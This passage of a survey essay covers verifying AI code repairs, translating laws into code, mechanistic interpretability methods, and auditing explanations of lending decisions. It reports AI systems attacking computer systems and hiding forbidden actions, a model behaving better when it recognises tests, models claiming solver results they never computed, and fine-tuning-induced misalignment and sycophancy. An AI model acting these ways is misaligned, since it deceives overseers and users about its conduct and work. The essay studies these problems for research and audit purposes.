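Kang and colleagues also gave the explanations, rewritten as prose, to a simple coding agent called Agentless. The share of plausible patches rose from 29.2 to 47.0 per cent, a relative increase of 60.7 per cent. A patch counts as plausible if it passes the developers' test for the issue, but it may still be wrong. Explanations by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced a relative increase of only 11.1 per cent, partly because they were shorter and vaguer. In a sample of 30 issues that Agentless failed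 to fix despite an explanation, the most common problem was that the explanation described how the fault arose but not what the program should do.

### Proving that a repair is correct

A proof covers every input, including those that tests omit. In formal verification, a program called a verifier checks a proof that code meets its specification, an exact statement of what the code must do. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) applied this to the same 500 issues. AI agents wrote a specification and corrected code for each issue, and the verifier had to accept the corrected code and reject the faulty code.

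In one issue, the charting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the edges of the plot incorrectly. The specification has two parts:

- Every point (*x*, *y*) satisfies *x*min ≤ *x* ≤ *x*max and *y*min ≤ *y* ≤ *y*max.
- At least one point lies on each of the four edges.

The second part rules out programs that draw every histogram as a speck in a huge empty chart. The first part alone would allow such programs, and a verifier would accept them because their proofs would be valid.

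Each proof also depends on assumptions. The agents did not verify all the existing functions that a repair calls. Where necessary, they stated what those functions do and tested the statements against the real code. They also verified the repair in a language the verifier can handle, then checked by other means that the Python patch makes the same change.

Ma and colleagues then measured how much a specification helps an agent that has not seen the solution. They used Claude Opus 4.8 and counted an issue as resolved if the patch passed tests hidden from the agent. The ranges cover three verification languages.

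| What the agent had | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue and the code | 85.0% |
| A verifier as well, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The functions and files to change, but no specification | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 94.0–96.2% |

A correct specification helped a great deal, but the agent gained nothing by writing its own. Ma and colleagues had other language models audit specifications that Opus 4.8 wrote, and only 46.0 to 61.4 per cent passed. The most common fault was covering only part of what the issue required. Ma and colleagues call this a lack of faithfulness, but they are describing how well the specification matches the issue, not what caused an output.

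Passing the hidden tests did not show that a patch was correct either. Of the 425 patches that passed without any specification, auditors found 134 that behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input. Some of those differences may concern behaviour the issue never mentioned, so not all are necessarily mistakes.

With a structured specification in plain English, the agent resolved 97.8 per cent of issues as measured by hidden tests, at least as many as with a formal specification. The figure fell to 80.0 per cent when auditors searched for differences between the agent's patches and the developers' fixes. Ma and colleagues conclude that only a formal specification closes the gap between passing tests and being correct. The comparison is less direct than this suggests, because they checked the patches written with a formal specification by proof against that specification rather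 than by the same search.

### A valid proof of the wrong requirement

Another Django issue shows how a verified specification can fail to capture the intended behaviour. Django has a form field in which people choose a day, month and year. Anyone could crash the server by submitting the year 1234567821345678, which is too large for Python's date function. The existing code handled impossible dates such as 31 February by returning the numbers as text. Opus 4.8 did the same for oversized years, whereas the developers' fix returns "0-0-0", which the form rejects as invalid.

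| Date submitted | Opus 4.8's patch returns | Developers' fix returns | Result in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2017 | The formatted date | The formatted date | OK |
| 31 February 2017 | 2017-2-31 | 2017-2-31 | Fallback |
| 1 January 1234567821345678 | 1234567821345678-1-1 | 0-0-0 | Fallback |

Opus 4.8's specification allowed only two results, "OK" and "fallback". The verifier accepted it, and the faulty original code would have failed it. But the specification left out the text the program returns, so both patches satisfy it. All three auditors rejected the specification for this reason, although they found no fault with what it did cover. They had an advantage over an ordinary reviewer because they had seen the developers' fix and knew the answer should be "0-0-0".

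In one run of 500 issues, the verifier accepted 498 of Opus 4.8's solutions, but 69 of those failed the hidden tests.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes the problem in general terms. A person makes a claim, someone turns it into an artefact that a computer can process, and a tool gives a verdict on the artefact. If the tool is reliable, its verdict on the artefact can be trusted, but someone still has to judge whether the artefact expresses the claim. In the Django case, the claim was that the form must handle oversized years correctly, and the artefact was a specification with two possible results.

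Mathematicians have the same difficulty with Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis and colleagues, 2026) compares a published Lean version of a proof about fluid flow with the text it was supposed to formalise. Eigner and colleagues report that one estimate in the Lean version involved *m* + 5 derivatives instead of *m* + 4. Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always tell whether such a translation is faithful.

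That rules out a perfect automatic check, but translations can still become very good. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested models on translating mathematical statements into Lean. An AI judge accepted 83 per cent of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and the same share of those by Claude Opus 5.5, but only 21 per cent of GPT-5.2's single attempts. The researchers reviewed the 54 translations by the two newer models that the judge had rejected, and attributed only 4 of the rejections to translation errors.

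Eigner and colleagues recommend two checks that a developer or lawyer could also use. The first is to translate the artefact literally back into a sentence. The Django specification would become "a rejected date produces a fallback", which might prompt a developer to ask which fallback. The second is to change one condition and run the tool again. If the change should affect the result but doesn't, the artefact probably does not depend on that condition.

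### Regulations as code

A regulation can also be written as a program that takes the facts of a case and reports whether someone broke a rule. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, used GPT-5 to translate provisions into code with three parts: when the provision applies, what counts as compliance, and how the provision affects others. For example, Article 26(2) of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act requires an organisation that outsources the processing of personal data to let people look up the contractor at any time. In simplified form, the code is:

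```python
applies = is_data_controller and outsources_processing
complies = contractor_disclosed and accessible_at_any_time
violation = applies and not complies
```

In June 2020 an agency outsourced 170 million facial images to 24 companies, and it disclosed this on its website in October 2021. A language model working without the code concluded that the agency had complied because it had disclosed the contractors. Code-as-Auditor broke each condition down into who had to do what, when and where, so it checked whether the agency had made the disclosure in June 2020. The agency had not, and Code-as-Auditor reported a violation.

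A second language model reads the description of the case and answers these questions with "true", "false" or "no evidence", and the code combines the answers. A lawyer can see which answer led to the finding and challenge it. The "no evidence" answers also show her what information is missing, although the model may have overlooked evidence in the description.

Kim and colleagues compared Code-as-Auditor with five other methods, using F1, which combines recall and precision, to measure how well each identified violations.

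| Law | Code-as-Auditor | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 90.7 | 87.6 |
| GDPR | 61.2 | 57.8 |
| Korean Personal Information Protection Act | 55.3 | 43.0 |

The Korean cases come from 406 decisions by the country's data protection authority. Code-as-Auditor found 80 per cent of the violations, but its F1 of 55.3 implies that only about 42 per cent of the violations it reported were real. This is good enough to give an auditor a list of points to investigate, but far too unreliable for automatic enforcement. Real case files may be harder, because the test used GPT-5's summaries of cases the authority had already decided. However, the model that answered the questions was small, and a stronger one might do better.

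GPT-5 revised its code up to ten times in response to comments from an AI verifier. Without these revisions, the code did not run, but with 14 rounds, the score on the Korean cases fell by 16.3 points. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the process can show that the code is a well-formed decision procedure, but not that it preserves the statute's meaning.

### When models translate the same law differently

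In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) tested how far language models' formal translations of the same law agree. They asked nine models to turn each of ten EU provisions, including Article 22 of the GDPR, into a tree of yes-or-no conditions. A program called a SAT solver then searched for combinations of facts on which two translations gave different results. Of the 304 pairs that had enough in common to compare, about half disagreed on at least one case.

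One of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6, then turned selected disagreements into short stories that a lawyer could judge. One story was about a system that infers people's race from their faces and is sold to police forces. Four models' translations of Article 5 of the AI Act prohibited the system and four allowed it. The models disagreed about whether the article's exception that mentions law enforcement also requires the police to have acquired the data lawfully. The European Commission and civil-society groups also read the exception differently. Checking the translations could not show which was correct, because the disagreement is about the law itself.

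Other disagreements came from plain mistakes. In a rule on unfair contract terms, one model required two conditions where either was enough. The comparison exposed this error because other models got the rule right, but it cannot expose an error that all the models share. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), which translates Texas statutes into logic and back into English, has a similar weakness. Its check misses an error if the same condition disappears in both directions.

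Contracts are difficult to translate into logic because they leave so much unsaid. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) examined whether conclusions follow logically from clauses in confidentiality agreements. A conclusion follows if it cannot be false when the clause is true. Suppose a clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. Many lawyers would infer that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. This does not follow logically, because the agreement might not state the purpose. The researchers relabelled 71 conclusions that an existing dataset had treated as following from a clause, because each needed an assumption that the clause did not contain.

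The researchers also had five models translate the clauses into logic and asked them to run a solver on the translations. The models sometimes reported an answer without running the solver, and that answer contradicted the one the solver would have given. A lawyer who receives a "formally verified" conclusion should therefore ask for the solver's own output, just as a developer should look for the test run in an agent's log. Measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 83.0 per cent of cases when it reported the answer itself and in 74.5 per cent when the researchers ran the solver on its translations.

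Translation works much better for tax forms. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, turned American tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of Lean. One function calculates the limit on the deduction for state and local taxes in 2025. For most taxpayers with an income of *A* dollars, the limit is

max(10,000, 40,000 − 0.3 × max(0, *A* − 500,000)).

Someone with an income of $550,000 can therefore deduct up to $25,000, and can check the calculation by hand. GPT-6 wrote a program that got 95 per cent of the test returns completely right at the first attempt. After GPT-6 corrected the program using a separate set of returns, the program got all 51 test returns right. When GPT-6 worked out the returns directly, with web access, it got only 66 per cent right.

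Tax forms are unusually easy to translate into a program. The tax authority writes the instructions for ordinary taxpayers, and completed returns show the correct value for every box, so an error is easy to locate. But correct results on 51 returns do not prove that the program is right for every taxpayer.

### "Reasonable" and arguments by analogy

Many legal rules use terms that legislators left open so that courts can decide case by case. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives "reasonable", "good faith" and "material" as examples of what the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called open texture. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that nobody can break such terms down into a fixed list of factors.

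A programmer who replaces "within a reasonable time" with "within 30 days" creates a new rule. The new rule may be sensible and is easier to check, but proving that someone broke it does not prove that they broke the law. One of the Korean cases involved a duty to tell people about a data breach "without delay". The organisation told them roughly four months after the police first reported the breach, and Code-as-Auditor correctly found a violation. To judge a delay of four days, the code would have needed a time limit that the statute does not provide.

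A program may still be able to check parts of an open-textured argument. *Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests that a court weighing constitutional rights could be required to discuss every right affected. A program could check whether the court left one out, but it could not decide how much weight each right deserves.

Arguments by analogy raise a similar difficulty. A lawyer who relies on a precedent has to show that its facts resemble her client's in the ways that matter, and the two sides often disagree about which ways those are. Kim and colleagues leave analogy to future work. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) combines rule-based reasoning with analogy for a Dutch rule that can undo pre-bankruptcy transactions that harm creditors. A program applies the rule's structure, and a language model settles the open terms by comparing the case with earlier judgments. A lawyer can verify the program's steps,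 but she has to read the judgments to assess the comparison, which may well decide the case.

### The reasons for the model's output

A correct account of a fault or a rule does not explain why a model produced its output. AutoCodeSherpa's conditions describe what SymPy does with nested functions, not why an agent chose a particular patch. Opus 4.8 made the same mistake about oversized years in two separate runs, so random word choice probably did not cause it, but the proofs do not show what did. Likewise, a lawyer could use a coded statute to prove that a loan refusal was unlawful without learning why the lender's model refused.

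The exception is a system in which the code itself makes the decision. If a tax authority calculates someone's deduction with the program that Han and colleagues describe, the program's steps faithfully explain the result. Code-as-Auditor is only a partial exception, because its code faithfully explains how a language model's answers led to a finding of violation, but not why the model gave those answers.

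## Analysis of a model's internal computations

Researchers can investigate why a model gave a particular output by studying the computation that produced it. This internal analysis, also called mechanistic interpretability, examines the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing an input. For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand, and each layer updates these numbers by adding its output to them. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to write it.

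### Reading a model from the inside

Suppose a bank removes applicants' names and sex from loan applications before a language model assesses them. A lawyer suspects that the model infers sex from other details and treats women worse.

A researcher with access to the model could train a probe, a small classifier that looks for one property in the activations. She collects the activations *a* for applicants whose sex she knows, and fits a direction *w* and a number *b* so that

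*p* = *σ*(*w* · *a* + *b*)

is close to 1 for women and close to 0 for men. The function *σ* turns any number into a probability. If the probe also works on new applications, the activations contain information about sex, but the model may not use it. To test this, the researcher deletes the part of the activations that lies along *w*,

*a′* = *a* − [ (*w* · *a*) / (*w* · *w*) ] *w*

and lets the model finish. The probe now gives everyone the same result, *σ*(*b*). If some refusals become approvals, the model was using something that lies along *w*, though this could be occupation as well as sex. If no decision changes, the model may still be using sex, because the activations can hold the same information in other directions.

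Unlike a probe, which detects only the property its builder chose, the logit lens can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. It takes the activations at an intermediate layer, applies the conversion that normally follows the last layer, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. If "woman" appeared in the list while the model was processing an application that never mentioned sex, a researcher could alter the activations for that concept and see whether the decision changed.

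Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced a newer version, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The lens estimates how changes at an intermediate layer affect what the model writes later, averaged over many positions in text. Some positions give very noisy estimates, so in *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey grouped similar activations and largely discarded the groups that gave poor readings.

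A sparse autoencoder is a second model that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features:

*a* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₖ*d*ₖ

Each feature *i* has a fixed direction *dᵢ*, and *fᵢ* is how active it is. There may be millions of features, but almost all have zero activity for any one token, so the output is a short list of active features. Researchers name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. They test a feature by adding its direction to the activations or subtracting it while the model runs (called steering) and checking whether the behaviour changes as the name suggests.

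Researchers disagree about whether they need this second model. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that people can understand most of a network's own neurons, the individual units in its layers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

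A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. To find one, researchers often use activation patching, which *From Observation to Explanation* (2026) describes for code-writing models. They run the model on a prompt and on an altered version, then copy activations from one run into the other at chosen places. If copying the activations at one place restores the original answer, the answer depends on information carried there.

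Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, traced part of a circuit behind wrong answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about the same as guessing. Features that detected harm interacted with a refusal feature, and this interaction kept the model from using the correct answer in the question. Subtracting the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent. The researchers present these results as preliminary, and the model is now old.

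Influence functions trace an output to training examples instead of to parts of the model. They estimate how the model's loss on the output, a measure of how unlikely the model considers it, would change if developers removed a training example *z* and retrained:

change in loss ≈ (1/*n*) *g*ₓᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*_z

Here *n* is the number of training examples. The gradients *g*ₓ and *g*_z describe how small changes in the weights would affect the loss on the output and on the example. *H* describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. A large positive result suggests that the model would be less likely to give this output without the example. The direct test is to remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model and see whether the output changes.

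Orgad and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Koh and Liang found mislabelled training data this way. They also cite a robotics project that matched or beat the best existing results using only 33 per cent of its original data. Tracing the source is harder when no single example stands out. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) note that a model trained on another model's answers can pick up unwanted traits even after developers remove every document that obviously displays them.

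### Judging internal analysis by the decisions it enables

Orgad and colleagues argue that researchers should judge work on internal analysis by what it lets people do. They rate it on how precisely it specifies an action (concreteness) and how strong the evidence is that the action helps (validation).

The claim "Layers 7 and 9 interact together" is not very concrete or well validated. To make it more concrete, the researcher would have to tell the developer which mistakes the interaction causes and what to change. To validate it, someone would have to make the change and show that the mistakes became rarer without new ones appearing. *From Observation to Explanation* is more concrete because it proposes to find the circuits behind particular errors in AI-written code and repair them, but its main experiments, on models with about 7 billion weights, have not been run yet.

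Orgad and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that the field falls short. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. This is a rough indication at best, since authors had a special reason to emphasise practical uses and reviewers to demand them. A comparison called AxBench provides stronger evidence. In it, prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) often steered language models better than internal methods did. A developer who can fix a behaviour by rewriting an instruction has little reason to study the model's activations.

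Most internal methods also require access to the weights, which companies usually keep secret for their most capable models. A software team that uses such a model over the internet cannot train a probe on it.

One objection to the proposal is that nobody can predict which discoveries will become useful. Model editing, which changes selected weights to correct a behaviour, supports this objection. It drew on a 2021 finding about how one part of each layer stores information, and Orgad and colleagues rate that finding low on both dimensions. They reply that exploratory research remains valuable and that they want to track practical use without requiring it of every study.

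Orgad and colleagues prefer a standard that includes performance and the needs of users as well as safety. Others consider safety the only proper goal, partly because the same insights could make models more capable. Some sceptics doubt that internal analysis can be useful at all. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence of an advantage over simpler methods, but they point to some successes and note that the field is young. They ask researchers to include prompting and fine-tuning in their comparisons.

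### Repairing outdated knowledge in code-writing models

*Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides one such comparison. Code-writing models learn how software libraries worked at the time of training, and keep writing code for old versions after the libraries change. For example, a new release removed the `loop` parameter from the function `wait_for`, but a model still wrote a comma and then `loop` where correct code has a closing bracket.

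Their method, ASTRA, needs a description of the change and a correct solution. It then works as follows:

1. **Find the failing tokens.** ASTRA runs the model on the correct solution and marks every token whose logit is not at least 5 higher than that of its strongest rival. If the comma's logit is 2 higher than the bracket's, the repair has to gain 7.
2. **Choose neurons.** It scores each neuron by how active it is and how strongly its contribution affects the difference between the two logits. It keeps the highest-scoring neurons in the highest-scoring quarter of the layers.
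3. **Calculate the repair.** It solves a set of equations to find a small change to these neurons' output weights that corrects all the failing tokens together.
4. **Repeat.** Later layers react to the change, so ASTRA checks the tokens again and makes further corrections, for up to ten rounds.

Gu and colleagues tried this on 622 Python and 708 Rust tasks with three models. They then gave each repaired model the original task, without mentioning the library change, and ran the code it wrote against tests. The table compares ASTRA with low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, and with STAR, an earlier internal repair method.

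| Model | Language | Unrepaired | Fine-tuning | STAR | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | Python | 7.4% | 7.7% | 25.1% | 40.2% |
| MiniCPM5-1B | Rust | 6.2% | 11.6% | 45.2% | 77.1% |
| OpenCoder-8B | Python | 17.4% | 23.5% | 39.7% | 61.9% |
| OpenCoder-8B | Rust | 37.1% | 52.4% | 64.0% | 90.8% |
| OxCoder-9B | Python | 20.3% | 45.2% | 44.1% | 47.3% |
| OxCoder-9B | Rust | 32.5% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 82.8% |

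On average, 66.7 per cent of ASTRA's repairs worked, compared with 48.4 per cent for STAR. A repair took 2.7 seconds. But for OxCoder-9B on Python, ASTRA was not significantly better than fine-tuning, which was about twice as fast on average.

Gu and colleagues also measured whether repairs changed the code that models wrote for unrelated problems. A score for similarity to reference solutions fell by 0.14 and 2.03 per cent on the two larger models and by 4.11 per cent on the small one. They made each repair on a fresh copy of the model, so the experiment does not show whether hundreds of repairs would work on one model. Earlier studies found that repeated edits can damage general abilities. Gu and colleagues did not compare ASTRA with putting the new documentation in the prompt, because that leaves the model unchanged. Adding the documentation to the prompt may well be easier for a team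 with one tool, whereas a repair to the model applies in every tool that uses it.

ASTRA's success does not prove that the neurons it changed caused the fault. Gu and colleagues calculated which neurons would contribute most to a repair that was free to change any neuron in a layer, and compared them with the neurons most strongly implicated in the failure. The two sets shared 15 to 20 per cent of their combined neurons, compared with about 2 per cent expected for unrelated sets. Changing any of many different sets of neurons can produce the same correction, so a developer who fixes a behaviour by changing a neuron cannot conclude that the neuron caused the fault.

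Identifying the neurons involved still helped. ASTRA repaired 61.1 per cent of a subset of OpenCoder-8B's Python tasks when it chose neurons by its own score, but at most 27.9 per cent when it used either of two common alternatives.

### Tracing bad behaviour to a feature

ASTRA's users already know what the model should have written, but developers who see only a general pattern of bad behaviour need help finding the cause. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) examines a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The model then began to behave badly in unrelated conversations too.

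They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers that the model had given to the same prompts. For each answer, they estimated how much each feature had contributed:

*δ* = −(*g* · *d*) [ (*a* − *ā*) · *d* ]

Here *d* is the feature's direction, *a* the model's activations and *ā* their average over many prompts. The gradient *g* measures how the loss on the answer responds to a small change in the activations. Suppose *g* · *d* is −0.5 and the activation along *d* is 2 above average. Then *δ* is 1, so resetting the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 1 and make the answer roughly 2.7 times less likely. The estimate can be poor if the gradient changes much between the actual and average activations.

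Dupre la Tour and Mossing selected the 100 features whose contributions differed most between bad and good answers. They steered models with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the results. More of these features changed the behaviour than in a comparison set of 100 features, chosen because their activity differed most between the faulty model and a sound one. Developers often lack a sound version of the model, and the new method doesn't need one for its search.

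They repeated the experiment with a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have, using 148 pairs of answers. The same feature ranked first in both experiments. Most texts that activated it were heated political arguments, so they called it the "provocative" feature. Adding it to a sound model increased misaligned behaviour by 53 per cent and undesirable endorsement by 40 per cent.

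These two figures show that the feature can cause such behaviour, but they don't measure how much of the original fault was due to it. Subtracting some features from the faulty models reduced bad behaviour, which is better evidence that those features contributed to it. But Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not compare this with the obvious repair of retraining the health model on accurate information. A developer who learned only that a "provocative" feature was active would still need to trace the behaviour back to the training data to find that the health data had caused it.

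### What the laboratories now expect

The laboratories that have invested most in internal analysis have reduced their ambitions for it while using it more. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind described a similar shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring the results.

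Anthropic made this change partly because written reasoning has become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led a model to act this way, and they may not be able to learn this from the text it wrote.

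Audits before release show most clearly what these methods can add. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0 per cent of the time in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's internal activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

Anthropic has also tried to make activations readable as text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its written output did not mention this. The training does not directly reward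 faithful explanations, only accurate reconstruction, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

### What a developer can do with the results

A developer who has the model's weights can test an internal explanation by changing the component it describes. She can also make a narrow repair, but she then needs to check that the model still handles other inputs properly. Gu and colleagues compare such a repair to a hotfix, a quick correction that developers make between larger updates and can store separately and undo.

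A developer can use a model's internal features to warn of errors in its code, but the absence of a warning may mean little. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that features predicted errors in a model's code with an F1 of 0.821, while features meant to identify correct code reached only 0.504. A warning could reasonably prompt a review of the code, but a prediction that the code is correct would not justify skipping the tests.

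Internal analysis can also show whether a repair was superficial. Shone and Dunlap examined methods meant to make models forget hazardous knowledge and found that most of those they tested appeared to hide it instead. A developer who measured only the model's answers might believe the knowledge was gone.

### Whether a lawyer or court needs this much detail

Lawyers usually don't need to analyze a model's internal computations to answer their questions. A but-for test can show whether two defaults caused a refusal without anyone having to find the neurons that represent defaults. Neither Regulation B nor the judgment in CK's case requires an account of a model's components, and an applicant would have little use for one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that compliance for AI agents that work in many steps is more likely to depend on reconstructing the inputs, tool calls, approvals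 and outcomes.

Internal evidence would also be hard for a court to weigh. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) cites research suggesting that the same behaviour may have several valid internal explanations, and warns of "explanation theater" in audits. Two experts could present different circuits, each supported by experiments, and a judge would have no easy way to choose between them. Proving that a model lacks a forbidden mechanism is even harder, and Orgad and colleagues consider this problem largely unsolved, even when outsiders have the weights.

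Examining a model's internal computations is most useful when changing the input cannot answer the question. The bank in the earlier example had already removed sex from its applications, so the lawyer cannot change that entry to test whether sex affects the decision. She could change details that might reveal sex, such as occupation or a career break, but many of these are also legitimate evidence about income. Deleting the model's internal representation of sex would be a more direct test, if the researcher could show that the deletion left other relevant information intact.

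An audit that uses invented applications may be misleading if the system can recognise them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results show that a model can behave better in tests than it ordinarily does. There is no comparable evidence about lenders' models, and a conventional credit-scoring model is unlikely to be able to recognise a test. A regulator auditing a system built on a capable language model would have more reason to worry, and to ask for internal tests or records of real decisions.

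Some financial firms are interested in such methods. Amodei (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI's opacity kept it out of many high-stakes financial uses. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, October 2026), two Barclays analysts described their method for monitoring AI by analysing its internal computations. A bank can do this work because it has specialist staff and, for some models, the weights. An applicant's lawyer has neither and would probably need a court or regulator to appoint an expert.

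If the lawyer does need internal evidence, a count of changed decisions will be more useful to her than a circuit diagram. The expert should report how many refusals became approvals after the intervention, and how many decisions changed after a similar intervention on something unrelated to the dispute.

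## Explanations supplied by the party under review

A developer debugging her own program usually wants the true explanation. If an explanation is false, the repair based on it will probably fail, and she can look again. A lender defending its refusal of a loan has different interests, because an accurate explanation could become the applicant's best evidence of discrimination. The lender also chooses the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and how much of the result to disclose.

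Legal review and debugging can overlap. A lender's own engineers need accurate explanations to find faults, and a software team that buys a model may depend on the supplier's explanation of it, much as a loan applicant depends on the lender's.

### Innocuous scores for a biased model

In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed that a model can discriminate by race or sex while its LIME and SHAP scores look innocuous. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) cites this work and several later demonstrations. It also quotes Bordt and colleagues' 2022 conclusion that after-the-fact explanations are "highly problematic in an adversarial context", where the people giving and receiving the explanation have conflicting interests.

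This problem can arise even if the lender hasn't tampered with its model. Suppose a credit model takes 8 points off the score of anyone who lives in certain districts, where most residents belong to one ethnic minority. The pass mark is 60. An applicant from one of these districts scores 55 and would have scored 63 elsewhere. Her lawyer suspects that district is a proxy, or stand-in, for ethnicity, which the model never receives.

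If a quarter of SHAP's reference group lives in the affected districts, her score for district is −6. If the lender compares her only with people from the same districts, the score is 0. Both scores are correct, and the lender could defend the second as a comparison with similar people, but a score of 0 would lead many readers to think that district did not matter. A reviewer should always ask which reference group the lender used.

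Later work on detecting false explanations offers little help to individual applicants. One approach is to collect many explanations and check them against the decisions. If a lender tells an applicant that it refuses everyone like her with two recent defaults, then approves a similar person with two recent defaults, the explanation is wrong. Yadav and colleagues object that this puts the whole burden on customers, who rarely see anyone's explanation but their own. They also cite a 2024 result by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg that auditing explanations of individual decisions in this way is hard.

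Such explanations are hard to check partly because they often apply only to very similar applicants. Twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million profiles. If applicants were spread evenly over them, a consumer group with 200 refusal letters would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding even two people with the same profile. The chance would be higher in practice because real applicants are less evenly spread, but finding no contradiction among the letters would still prove little.

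Slack and colleagues' work shows what a lender could do, but it isn't evidence that any lender has done it. Lenders can also give false reasons much more easily, as Earnest's employees allegedly did by picking them from a menu.

### What a reviewer can check with more access

The lawyer's chances of proving her suspicion depend mostly on what the lender, a regulator or a court lets her examine.

| Access | What she can establish about district | What remains open |
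|---|---|---|
| The explanation alone | Whether the lender admits using it | Whether the explanation is true |
| Queries to the system | Changing only the district raises the score from 55 to 63 | Whether the same model made the original decision |
| Logs and a frozen version | How many real refusals the deduction caused | Why the model makes the deduction |
| Weights and training data | How the model learned it, and whether the lender could do without it | Whether some other combination of features also stands in for ethnicity |

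A lawyer who has only the refusal letter can correct errors about her client, such as a wrong address. If the letter mentions the client's district, she can investigate that further. If it mentions only a short credit history, she cannot tell whether district played no part in the decision or the lender left it out.

The right to query the system helps much more. She can answer the but-for question for her client with a single query that uses a different district, and further queries show whether other applicants lose the same 8 points. To show that the deduction falls mainly on one ethnic group, she needs information from outside the model, such as census figures for each district.

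She also has to trust that the lender is answering from the model it used to refuse her. Yadav and colleagues warn that a company could use one model for decisions and another for explanations, swap models for particular inputs, or change the model after an audit. Even an honest lender may have retrained its model since the refusal.

A useful log entry records the exact inputs, the model version, the score and the time of the decision. If the lender has kept a copy of that version, an auditor can rerun the application and should get exactly the original score of 55. Any other score means that the inputs, the model or the surrounding software differ from those used for the decision, or that the log is wrong.

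The auditor can then rerun every logged decision without the deduction. Suppose 500 of 10,000 decisions change from refusal to approval, and 350 of those 500 applicants belong to the minority, which makes up only a fifth of all applicants. This is much stronger evidence than one client's result. But the logs may not record ethnicity. If the auditor infers it from the district, she will find that the deduction falls on the minority partly because she used district to decide who belongs to it. She needs a separate source for ethnicity, such as a survey of applicants.

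With the weights and training data, the auditor can investigate the cause of the deduction. Borrowers in those districts may have defaulted more often, or the lender may have approved so few people there that it has little evidence of anyone repaying. She can retrain the model without district and compare the two versions. If the new model predicts repayment about as well, the lender can no longer use accuracy, its best argument, to justify including district. If the same applicants still lose points, another feature, such as the branch where they applied, may be acting as a proxy instead. An expert could also look for ethnicity in the model's internal activations, but this is unnecessary for a scorecard because anyone can read the 8-point deduction in a table.

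Logs and a frozen version of the model would be enough for most disputes about a single refusal, and they cost the lender little to keep. But the lender has to start keeping them before the dispute, because nobody can rerun a deleted model.

### Proving that the explanation came from the model

Lenders often resist this kind of access because they want to keep their models secret. Yadav and colleagues' system, ExpProof, uses cryptography to let a customer check how a lender computed her explanation without seeing the model's weights.

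The first is a commitment, a short string that the lender computes from the weights and publishes. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the lender cannot later find different weights that match it. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the lender show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A lender that tries to prove a false statement has only a negligible chance of succeeding.

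ExpProof uses a version of LIME, with its altered copies of the application, and works as follows:

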